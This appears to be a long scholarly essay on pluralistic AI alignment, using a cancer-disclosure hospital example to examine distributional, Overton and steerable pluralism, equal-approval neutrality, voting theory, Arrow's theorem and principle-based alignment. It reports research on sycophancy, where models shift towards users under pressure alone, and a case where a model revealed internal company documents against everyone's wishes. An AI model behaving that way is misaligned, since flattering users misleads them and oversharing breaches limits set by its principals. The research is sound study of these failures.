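The definition of steerability doesn't cover cases where nobody names a perspective. The daughter, for example, has only described her father's illness. The developers could have the model ask which perspective she wants, explain both views, adopt the majority's, or guess hers from her surname or the language she writes in. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model can respond to a demographic label with stereotypes. They recommend testing models on questions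 where groups barely differ, because different answers there don't reflect real differences between the groups. Even if the daughter does name a perspective, her father may not share it.

Distributional pluralism is the easiest of the three to measure. One common measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's rate and the population's for each answer. If the model recommends telling the father 95% of the time and silence 5% of the time, its distance from the population is ½(|0.95 − 0.70| + |0.05 − 0.30|) = 0.25. A quarter of its answers would have to change for it to match the population.

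This number can be misleading. A model that always recommended disclosure would be at a distance of 0.30, which is only slightly worse, even though it would never present the minority's view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 between three answers. A model that splits 70, 30 and 0 is only 0.1 away, but it omits a view that one person in ten holds.

A model can also get a perfect overall score while being wrong about every group. Suppose the population consists of two equally large communities, and 90% of the first and 50% of the second favour telling the father. A model that attributed 50% to the first and 90% to the second would still match the overall 70%, but its distance from each community would be 0.4. Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar case in which the distance is zero overall and 0.6 for each group. A claim that a model matches "the population"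 therefore means little until we know which population is meant and whether the model also matches the groups within it.

### Equal approval from both sides

A reply can mention every reasonable view and still treat one unfairly, for example by putting a weak argument for it at the end. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes letting the people who hold the views judge fairness, under a standard called *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial question, a system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would approve of, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral system should never change anyone's mind,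 because training a system to leave opinions unchanged would reward it for hiding good arguments.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a formal test. They first set aside any reply that another reply beats, meaning that one side approves of the other reply more and the other side approves of it at least as much. The replies that remain form the *Pareto frontier*. From these they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. With invented scores for the hospital question, the test works like this:

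| Reply | Approval from those who would tell him (70%) | Approval from those who would not (30%) | Gap | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends telling him | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Gives both views equal space | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Recommends silence | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Both sides approve equally of declining to answer, but both prefer the two-sided reply, so declining isn't on the frontier. Maximum equal approval selects the two-sided reply. This method gives the two sides equal weight whatever their size, whereas choosing by average approval would favour the reply that recommends telling him, because more people like it.

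It also differs from a count of the views a reply covers. Adding another view can only raise the count, but Stray and colleagues point out that it may lose the approval of people who dislike that view, and that long replies are harder to read.

They tested the idea on 20 contested American policy questions, such as abortion and gun control. They collected 1,600 replies from AI models to 200 prompts based on Reddit posts, and 7,434 people each rated one reply on each of four issues. For every issue, at least one combination of model and reply style scored above 0.60 with both sides. Replies with a short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Replies that argued only for the reader's own side averaged about 0.75, so presenting both sides lowered the score surprisingly little.

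The approval was fairly mild, though. These scores come from a five-point scale on which 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means agreeing. Some participants also objected strongly, which the average doesn't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided reply than for a one-sided reply. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

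Such people create a problem for the test, because a side can shift the winning reply towards its own view by becoming harder to please, or by pretending to be. Suppose those who favour silence in the hospital example came to find any mention of disclosure offensive, and their approval of the two-sided reply fell to 0.40. A reply that leaned their way and scored 0.50 with both sides would then win.

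Another old objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues answer that equal approval already gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, and that people often dispute which side has the power. They accept that equal weight may sometimes be wrong. In the hospital, for instance, we might think patients' approval should count for more than relatives', because the patients are the ones dying.

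### Who decides what is reasonable?

Sorensen and colleagues place an answer in the Overton window if it has either evidence or popular support. If many people favour hiding a cancer diagnosis from the patient because they believe bad news hastens death, their answer counts as reasonable even if the belief is false. Popularity can also exclude answers, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct, and not just reasonable, if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. In a population that almost unanimously hid such diagnoses, an Overton-pluralistic reply might have left out the few who thought patients had a right to know.

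Someone also has to choose the cut-off. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support. In the example, silence is a reasonable answer if the minimum is 25% but not if it is 35%. The choice of population matters just as much, because a view with 30% support across the hospital group might have 80% support at one of its hospitals. Researchers have paid little attention to the choice of population. Wu and Bodhwani found only four papers on Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none defined the range of views separately for a country or a smaller group.

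Stray and colleagues suggest a rule that makes the cut-off less arbitrary. If a reply has room for *k* views, any group with sufficiently similar opinions that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is entitled to have its position represented. The 30% who favour silence would be guaranteed a place in a reply with room for four views, but not in one with room for three. The rule allots space by how many people hold a view, so a good argument that nobody has adopted yet gets none, and somebody still has to choose *k*.

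Developers also have to decide what to do about harmful views. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a distributionally pluralistic model would often repeat harmful opinions if they were common. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the stronger claim that mirroring a population may amplify its biases. Exact matching would only reproduce those biases unless something else amplified them, such as users trusting a machine's opinion more than a neighbour's, which is plausible for a medical assistant.

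As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues mention first filtering the answers through a window of reasonableness. Suppose 60% of a population would tell any patient, 25% would tell none, and 15% would tell men but not women. If the developers remove the last view and rescale the others, the model gives the first answer 71% of the time and the second 29%. It is now 0.15 away from the real population, and it matches a population in which nobody holds the discriminatory view. This may well be the right model to build, but the developers can't justify it by saying that it reflects what people think.

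*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees with pluralists that training towards a single target is inadequate, but it allows Overton and steerable pluralism only for legitimate trade-offs above an "objective floor". Pluralists who filter out discrimination already have some kind of floor, so they disagree with the paper mainly about how high the floor should be and whether it is objective.

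### Five choices and who makes them

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that developers who call their systems pluralistic have made many contested choices without defending them. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* groups these choices under the acronym COMAL: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. Kasirzadeh explained them with examples from AI development in a short 2024 talk of the same title.

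*Criteria* are what the developers mean by values, such as helpfulness and honesty or a list from a psychological theory. *Origin* is whose values they are. *Measurement* is how the developers learn what those values are, for instance by having people compare pairs of answers or asking them for principles. *Aggregation* is how they combine the results and resolve conflicts. *Legitimacy* is who has the authority to make the other four choices, and by what process.

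The hospital's 70 to 30 split depends on all of these choices. Patients and caregivers disagreed sharply in Ghoshal and colleagues' Indian survey, so drawing values from one group instead of the other could reverse the majority. If there were just three options for each of the first four choices, developers could build 81 different systems and call each one pluralistic.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns that this freedom invites "pluralistic value-washing", where superficial pluralism disguises a system that follows a single set of values. For example, the hospital group could survey thousands of patients about greetings and tone and adapt both to each community, but still give everyone the same head-office line on disclosure, which is the question people disagree about. Kasirzadeh suggests publishing "value cards" that record the choices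 behind a system, which would make value-washing easier to spot.

Another critique, *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026), distinguishes pluralism in a system's outputs from pluralism in who has authority over its categories, its evaluation and appeals against it. If a system gave every family a faithful answer but the families could not challenge how it described them, it would be pluralistic only in its outputs.

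Pluralists can accept most of this. Sorensen and colleagues say they are not trying to settle whom to align AI with. Their definitions leave the population and the set of attributes unspecified, so anyone who applies them has to specify both, and others can then object to those choices. A developer who trains a model towards one "best" answer also chooses criteria, an origin, a measurement and a rule for combining results, usually less openly. Doubts about legitimacy therefore apply to every approach to alignment and aren't a reason to prefer a less pluralistic one.

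Kasirzadeh also makes a harder objection to answer, that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism and that treating it as good for everyone contradicts pluralism itself. Some people believe that their view of death is true, or that God commands it. An Overton-pluralistic reply presents that view as one reasonable position among several, which is exactly what they deny. Pluralists can say that the reply only describes what people think and leaves everyone free to believe that the others are wrong. This is a good partial answer, but a believer may still feel that the format favors pluralism. In *Position*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), including Sorensen, argue that AI can't be truly neutral about politics but can approximate neutrality. Similarly, an Overton-pluralistic reply may be fairer than the alternatives without being neutral between pluralists and everyone else.

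### Disagreement within a conversation

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argued that the three definitions overlook what matters most, which is how a system handles disagreement with its user. Their main concern is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user believes.

In the hospital example, suppose 70% of users say they favour telling the patient, 30% say they favour silence, and the assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers over all conversations then split 70 to 30, so their total variation from the population is zero, even though the assistant has given no user an opinion that differs from their own.

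Vishwarupe and colleagues think a pluralistic conversation requires three kinds of behaviour. *Scoping* means acknowledging that a view is one among several. *Signalling* means pointing out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence. *Repair* means changing position because of a new argument, new evidence or a value that the user hadn't considered, not because the user is insistent or annoyed. If the daughter writes that her father must never know and asks the assistant to agree, a pluralistic reply would mention that many patients in his position want to be told. If she then only repeats herself more angrily, the assistant shouldn't change its position.

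The researchers tested two models on conversations in which a user made a contested claim and then pressed it without offering new reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Of the replies that changed position, 18% of Claude's and 11% of GPT-4o's did so on principled grounds. Both models are now old. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and describe the study as illustrative. They also describe their figures for giving in to pressure as lower bounds, but they told the people coding the replies to count ambiguous changes as giving in, which should have raised those figures.

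The criticism of the definitions is only partly right. Sorensen and colleagues apply them to each prompt, and a message in which the daughter states her view is a different prompt from one in which she doesn't. For both prompts, an Overton-pluralistic model would have to cover the reasonable views, and a distributional model would have to match the population. A sycophantic model fails the distributional test when researchers examine the two kinds of message separately. Researchers can therefore use the definitions to detect sycophancy, but they will miss it if they average over all users.

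The definitions can't be used to determine why a model changed its answer, because they compare answers without considering how one led to the next. The conversational account adds this, but it is difficult to apply to values. If the daughter says for the third time that her family doesn't discuss death, she might be putting pressure on the assistant or telling it how deeply her family feels about this. One rater could call a change of position principled while another called it giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their standard of a good reason reflects their own background and could lead raters to mark down answers that defer to other traditions of knowledge. They propose using raters with a range of standards, or stating which standard a score assumes. That still leaves the question of which raters' standards count as reasonable.

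Steerable pluralism can also be hard to distinguish from sycophancy, since both give people an answer that fits their outlook. The difference is whether the user asked for an answer from that perspective. If the daughter asks how a family that shields its elders would approach the decision, the assistant should answer faithfully from that perspective. If she mentions that her family is like this and asks what to do, she hasn't asked it to leave out other views. A system could handle both cases by explaining the main views by default and adopting one of them on request. It could reserve population figures for questions about what people think.

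That arrangement answers many of the objections in the daughter's case, because an assistant can give her several views and leave the decision to her family. The managers, however, have to adopt one policy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system with several defensible options must select one, and can do so only by weighting the values implicitly, breaking the tie arbitrarily or deferring to people on each decision, which takes too much human time to work at scale. Deferring is feasible for a single hospital policy, but it leaves the managers with the same choice. Even a policy of asking each patient first would overrule the relatives who object to the patient being asked.

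## The view that disagreement should be settled by a voting rule

The managers could put their policy to a vote, but they would first have to choose a voting rule, and different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should use it too, since they already combine people's judgements whenever they train one system on many raters' comparisons.

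### Choosing the rule openly

Developers can switch voting rules without noticing. Standard training ranks answers roughly as the Borda count does. But according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict and discard the size of the majority as noise. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the earlier example with three replies to the daughter, 60% of raters ranked telling her father first, but asking him got the highest score. If training used only majority verdicts, telling him would come first because it wins both its contests.

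Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Four voters rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Rule | What it does with the ballots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Removes C, which has the fewest first places, and passes on its votes, so A beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
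| Ranked pairs | Compares options in pairs and, because the majorities conflict, ignores the narrowest one (A over B) | B, C, A |

Every option wins under one of the rules, so the ballots alone don't determine a winner. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a rule for its properties, such as how well it resists dishonest voting, and to apply it as an explicit step in training. For example, a jury could rank several answers to each prompt, and the rule would combine the rankings before the system learns from them. Developers could also predict how a representative sample of the public would rate each answer and combine the predictions, though this relies on guessing people's views from their characteristics.

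Conitzer and colleagues expect a voting rule to make systems fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate about facts. The argument from accuracy doesn't apply to values. A diverse group may well be good at judging whether bad news shortens patients' lives, but its majority could still be wrong about whether to tell a patient. The stronger argument for an explicit voting rule is that a rule nobody has stated is very hard to challenge.

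### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the managers are considering three policies. Under A, doctors tell every patient the prognosis. Under B, they ask each patient how much he wants to know. Under C, they tell only the family. The voters form three groups of equal size:

- One group ranks them A, B, C, because it thinks patients should know the truth.
- One ranks them B, C, A, because it wants patients to choose and thinks blunt disclosure is cruel.
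- One ranks them C, A, B. It would leave the matter to families, but it would rather have doctors tell patients than ask them, because the question gives the news away and burdens the patient with a decision as well.

Two thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever policy the managers adopt, two thirds of the voters would prefer a particular alternative. If the managers hold two votes in a row, the order decides the result. A beats B and then loses to C, but if B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. Standard training doesn't settle the choice either, because each policy has an average win rate of one half. All three get the same score, and the assistant keeps whatever tendency it had before.

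The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a procedure that turns people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) entry gives five conditions for it, which in plain words are:

- It works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
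- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- There is no "dictator", meaning a person whose every strict preference the collective ranking shares, whatever the others want.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

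Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that people's actual rankings will produce a cycle, or that all voting rules are equally bad. It applies only to procedures that work from rankings, and only to choices among three or more options.

Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual lesson is to give up some independence. Gerry Mackie, discussed in the encyclopedia, offers one argument for doing so. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would have required the collective order of Gore and Bush to ignore how voters ranked either of them against Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot and was a relevant candidate. However, rules without independence, like the Borda count, are open to manipulation.

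### A sample that stands for everyone

Arrow assumed a short list of options and a complete ranking from every person, but a chatbot's developers have a few judgements from a few people about a tiny share of the questions it will face. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this situation using randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, each with that person's ranking of the possible outcomes. A procedure must use these data to choose a policy for all issues, including those nobody in the sample considered, from among the policies the system can carry out.

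For yes-or-no issues, Qiu scores a policy by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue. With probability at least 1 − δ, every available policy's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the whole population, provided that the sample contains at least

(*c*/ε²) × *V* × (log *V* + log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which the available policies can produce every possible combination of answers. The more flexible the policies are, the more easily one of them can fit the quirks of a sample, so the sample has to be larger. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as much data. The policy that agrees with the sample most often is then within 2ε of the best one available.

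This supports the use of sampling, but it guarantees less than the word "representative" suggests. If the same 70% of people outvote the same 30% on every issue, the best policy agrees with 70% of all judgements but none of the minority's. The guarantee fails if the sample isn't random, as when families keep some patients out of a survey. Somebody also has to decide how important each issue is, because that determines how often it appears in the sample.

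When issues have three or more outcomes, Arrow's problem returns, and no amount of data removes it. Qiu requires Arrow's conditions to hold only with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. The framework treats people as interchangeable, which excludes dictators. It adds a condition that the procedure must settle on an order for two outcomes whenever the population isn't evenly split between them. If the available policies can combine rankings in any way, no procedure meets all the conditions.

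Limiting the available policies sometimes avoids the impossibility. Qiu imagines a jury that refuses to punish a small burglary more harshly than a large one. The jury can always move a milder sentence up its ranking for the smaller burglary without breaking this rule, but it can't always move a harsher one up, so the changes that are always allowed run in one direction. If such changes form a loop through three or more outcomes on some issue, the impossibility holds. If no issue has such a loop, at least some sets of policies with that structure of allowed changes escape the impossibility, and Qiu leaves open whether all of them do.

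### What standard training gets wrong

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues proved that standard training may not respect unanimity, although the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues explain the result for reward models that describe each answer by a fixed list of features and score it with a weighted sum. Even when every rater prefers one answer to another, such a model can give the preferred answer the lower score.

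This happens because one set of weights has to fit every comparison. As a crude example, suppose a model scores replies only by length, and everyone ranks a 200-word reply first, a 10-word reply second and a 20-word reply third. From the two comparisons with the 200-word reply, the model learns that longer is better, so it scores 20 words above 10. Real models use many features, which makes such conflicts harder to spot. The theorem covers a broad family of training methods, and later work extended it to more complex models. It shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. The simple version also doesn't cover training the features along with the weights, which developers often do.

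Another problem is that adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose 70% of raters rank telling him first, asking him second and telling only the family third, while 30% rank asking him first, telling only the family second and telling him third. Telling him wins with an average win rate of 0.70, against 0.65 for asking him. The developers then add a reworded version of "tell only the family", and raters are evenly split between the two versions. Telling him stays at 0.70, but asking him rises to 0.77 and wins, because every rater prefers it to both versions.

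Chatbots produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. If each of the two versions counts for half, telling him wins again. But the remedy depends on how developers measure closeness, and a reply that advises telling him can differ by a single word from one that advises against it.

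### Ways round the theorem and what they cost

One way round Arrow's theorem is to collect scores instead of rankings. Suppose that in the three-way cycle, people who favour A score A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0. Those who favour B give 0, 10 and 5, and those who favour C give 2, 0 and 10. B wins with 19 points to C's 15 and A's 12. But adding up the scores assumes that a 9 means the same from everyone. If the 9 for B expressed no more enthusiasm than another group's 4, B would deserve 14 points and C should win. Arrow himself thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Scoring also gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

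Majority voting can produce a ranking without scores if the disagreement is restricted. Suppose the managers ask only how much of a prognosis doctors should volunteer, from nothing to everything. If each voter has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction, the voters' preferences are *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of such voters always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. When three options lie on a line, voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle one last. The preferences in the cycle are not single-peaked, because each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice. If the people who favour C preferred asking patients to telling them, B would beat both alternatives by two to one.

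The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. But developers can't rely on deliberation to do so, and a chatbot answers questions on far too many subjects for people to arrange them all along one line. If developers assume the pattern, they misrepresent everyone whose view doesn't fit it.

Choosing by lottery avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery would beat it, on average, in majority comparisons. In the cycle, each policy gets a one-in-three chance. Nash learning from human feedback aims for such a lottery by training a chatbot to compete against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues report that its worst-case loss of average welfare is about as small as any method can achieve when each rater supplies one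 comparison and nearly always picks the answer they value more.

However, a lottery doesn't protect a minority. If 70% of voters rank telling patients above every alternative, a maximal lottery chooses telling them every time. When the lottery leaves the result to chance, two patients with the same illness and the same wishes may get different treatment. A hospital could draw one policy for everybody, which would be fairer than letting the chair decide the order of votes, but a family that lost the draw might reasonably want a better explanation than chance.

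Some people would protect whoever does worst. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but protecting the worst-off favors the first, as does maximizing the product of people's utilities, which is called *Nash welfare*. One comparison per person isn't enough to apply these rules, because it doesn't show how strongly people feel. Two comparisons per person can be enough under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

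A strict worst-off rule can leave everyone else much worse off. It ranks a policy worth 1.1 to everyone above one worth 10 to 99% of people and 1 to the remaining 1%. Someone must also judge who is worst off. In the hospital, that might be a patient who hears a prognosis he never wanted to hear, or one who dies without a chance to say goodbye because nobody told him he was dying.

Developers can also keep several reward models, as Halpern, Micha and two colleagues proposed in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Without first sorting people into demographic groups, their method finds a small collection of models whose weighted preferences split between any two answers in the same proportion as people's do. Three equally weighted models with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B would reproduce the cycle exactly, whereas a single score predicts an even split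 on every pair. Halpern and colleagues mention several uses for such a collection, including showing users multiple answers or sampling one.

Matching those shares doesn't guarantee that the models resemble real people. If half a population ranks the policies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, people split evenly on every pair of policies. The same is true if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. The natural compromise is B in the first population and C in the second, but the shares are identical. A small collection of models may also leave out small groups. The managers still need one policy, so they would need a voting rule to combine the models' outputs.

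### Is one fair system impossible?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, say that fairly aligning a single system to many stakeholders is "impossible as such". They leave the argument to a separate manuscript, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*, by Henselmans and colleagues. They also cite work on the limits of aggregation, including some by the economist Amartya Sen.

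Sen proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people decide their own affairs. Suppose a sister and brother may each have inherited a fatal disease, and a doctor can tell the sister her result, tell the brother his, or tell neither. The sister would prefer that neither know, but she would rather be told herself than have her brother told. The brother wants one of them to know, preferably her. If each decides about their own result, telling neither ranks above telling her, and telling him ranks above telling neither. But both would rather the doctor told her than him, so the ranking forms a cycle.

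Results like Sen's and Arrow's show that no procedure can satisfy all of certain conditions for every set of preferences. They rule out a fair system only if fairness requires meeting all of those conditions in every case. By that standard, a hospital board or a parliament can't be fair either, since the theorems also apply to people. Calling fairness "impossible" is therefore misleading, because we still have good reasons to prefer some boards and parliaments to others.

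Giving people separate AI systems would avoid some conflicts, though not the managers' conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that little is lost if people who can't agree each run their own system, as long as these systems barely affect anyone else. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may conflict when they have to interact.

Libert and colleagues accept that the paradoxes disappear when every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it. They tested nine models on such easy cases, and some still failed. In one scenario, a company's lawyers reported errors in its internal documents, and a customer asked to read the online privacy policy instead. Claude Sonnet still insisted on giving details from the documents. Doing what everyone wants is consistent with voting theory, so failures like this one need a different remedy.

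Another proposal is to let AI agents negotiate. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents divide scarce hospital resources, such as intensive care beds and ventilators, among eight patients. One agent follows an ethical framework, for instance a rule that favours the worst-off patient. The other either has no such instructions or is told to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. After three rounds of debate, their joint allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent's own allocation met. The ethical agent restored some access for disadvantaged patients, but it didn't fully convert a biased opponent.

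The experiment used two older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and improving on two inadequate proposals is a fairly low bar. Negotiation also has its own version of a voting rule's problems, because someone chooses the agents, their instructions and the number of rounds. An agent that favours patients by race arguably shouldn't take part at all, and a compromise with it may still be unjust. Chaki and colleagues say that deliberation works within Arrow's limits and doesn't remove them. That may concede too much, because Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as fixed, and a good argument can change them.

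### Questions a voting rule leaves open

A voting rule doesn't determine who gets to vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest consulting a representative sample of everyone a system affects, or letting those people elect representatives, with others speaking for small children and animals. The hospital would still have to decide whether relatives should have as many votes as patients, and whether doctors who have given hundreds of prognoses should have more. The managers could put those questions to a vote, but they would first have to decide who could vote on them.

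Somebody also has to write the list of options. If nobody thinks of asking patients, B can't win under any rule. The options could be individual replies, general principles or probabilities of giving each reply, and people might well support a principle but dislike the replies that follow from it. Even a perfect vote doesn't ensure that the assistant will do what the voters chose. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place.

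The deepest objection is that values may not be the kind of thing that should be counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two cases in which the proposal is to give Paul some of Peter's money. In the first, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the second their positions are reversed. Paul is in favour and Peter is against both times, so a rule based only on their preferences has to treat the cases alike. Most people would treat them differently, because they care about why each man wants the money.

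Someone who believes that a dying man has a right to the truth doesn't think the right disappears when 51% vote against it. She might still accept the result, as people accept laws they voted against, because the hospital needs some policy and the vote was fair. But she would accept it only as a decision about what to do, and she could keep asking the majority for reasons.

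## The view that AI should follow principles people can accept despite disagreement

Some philosophers think AI systems should follow principles that people can accept while keeping their own views, whether or not anyone can show that the principles are true. For example, someone who loses a vote about what dying patients should be told can ask why she should accept the result, and "more people wanted it" is a weak answer. These philosophers think a better answer would be a principle she could accept without giving up her own view of death.

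### From instructions to values

Gabriel reaches this view by comparing six things a system could align with.

| Target | What the assistant would follow | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what the daughter types | Words taken literally can defeat their purpose |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | She may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | People choose things that hurt themselves or others, and those with few opportunities learn to want little |
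| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | A rational, informed person can still have cruel aims |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Her interests can conflict with her father's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or her society's | People disagree about values |

Gabriel chooses values, expressed as principles, because principles can incorporate the other targets. For example, a principle might let the daughter direct the assistant as she likes unless that would harm someone else. Principles can also cover matters that a count of people's preferences might leave out, such as animal welfare.

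Gabriel doubts that any current moral theory captures the whole truth, and adds that finding the true one wouldn't be enough to settle which principles AI should follow. People who reason carefully still reach different views of how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the "fact of reasonable pluralism". Someone who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, and a powerful system built on it would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that are fair rather than true.

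Someone who is sure their own view is true may not be persuaded by an appeal to fairness. If dying patients have a right to know they are dying, a hospital that keeps quiet out of fairness to families wrongs its patients, and every policy imposes something on someone. Defenders of fair principles have to show that the people who lose under them still have a reason to accept them that doesn't depend on changing their minds about death.

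### Common ground, or a choice made blind

One source of fair principles is an *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for agreement on a principle among people who support it for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for such agreement is human rights. Some people defend these rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see a contract between citizen and state. Writers have also found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

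People tend to agree less on the principles that would most help an assistant decide what to do. Rights against violence have wide support but don't settle most of its choices, while rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a 2019 analysis by Jobin and colleagues of 84 of these documents, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these words meant and whom they covered. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Even a real consensus may settle little. In Blackhall and colleagues' survey, the groups agreed about telling the family but not about telling the patient.

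Another source is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which imagines people choosing principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so that nobody can bias the choice. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and would probably keep some human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and perhaps even require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people most.

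In the hospital example, someone behind the veil wouldn't know whether they were the patient, the daughter or the doctor. They might favour asking each patient whether they want to know, because this slightly burdens those who would rather not know and greatly benefits those who would. But people behind the veil would still have to choose between the best average result and the best result for whoever does worst. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would go by the average, so the veil alone doesn't settle the choice. It also requires people to set aside the beliefs in dispute. A man who thinks of himself first as a member of his family may not recognise himself in someone choosing alone behind the veil.

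The remaining source of principles Gabriel considers is people's actual views. He is wary of adding up preferences, partly because of the voting theorems, and more hopeful about having people debate and vote on a system's most basic rules. A vote can give principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't, because people have endorsed them. Gabriel wants any process to be fair, inclusive and stable, and to give detailed guidance with few gaps. It should also allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is wrong. For example, a process that locked in the opinion of American hospital doctors in 1961, when most preferred to hide a cancer diagnosis, would not have met this last requirement.

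### A justification for everyone affected

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, turn the idea into an argument against two popular targets, the user's intentions and the trio "helpful, honest and harmless". Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI systems affect people besides their users, and those people hold different beliefs about value.
2. The operation of a system therefore needs a justification that it is possible to offer to all of them.
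3. Both popular targets are incomplete. They don't give a system enough guidance across many domains when several parties are involved.
4. The usual reasons for adopting either target are of the wrong kind, because they don't address everyone affected.
5. Principles that come out of a fair process can meet the standard of public justification, and can be complete and sensitive to context.
6. Such principles are therefore the right target for alignment.

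The daughter's question illustrates steps 3 and 4. If she intends to keep information from her father and the hospital intends to inform him, an assistant told to "follow the intentions" needs to know whose. Telling it to "be harmless" doesn't help either, because the daughter and the hospital disagree about which course harms him. Her request for silence might justify the assistant's silence to her, but it doesn't justify it to her father. Gabriel and Keeling add that their account reveals overlooked ways of being misaligned. An assistant that did exactly what the daughter wanted could be misaligned because nobody could justify its conduct to her father.

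Their subtitle describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, a claim is a reason to give a person something because it is owed to them, rather than because the result would be good overall. The father has a claim to information about his own body, but a medical student who would learn a lot from watching the conversation has no claim to be in the room. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes principles as setting out the proper scope and character of each party's claims.

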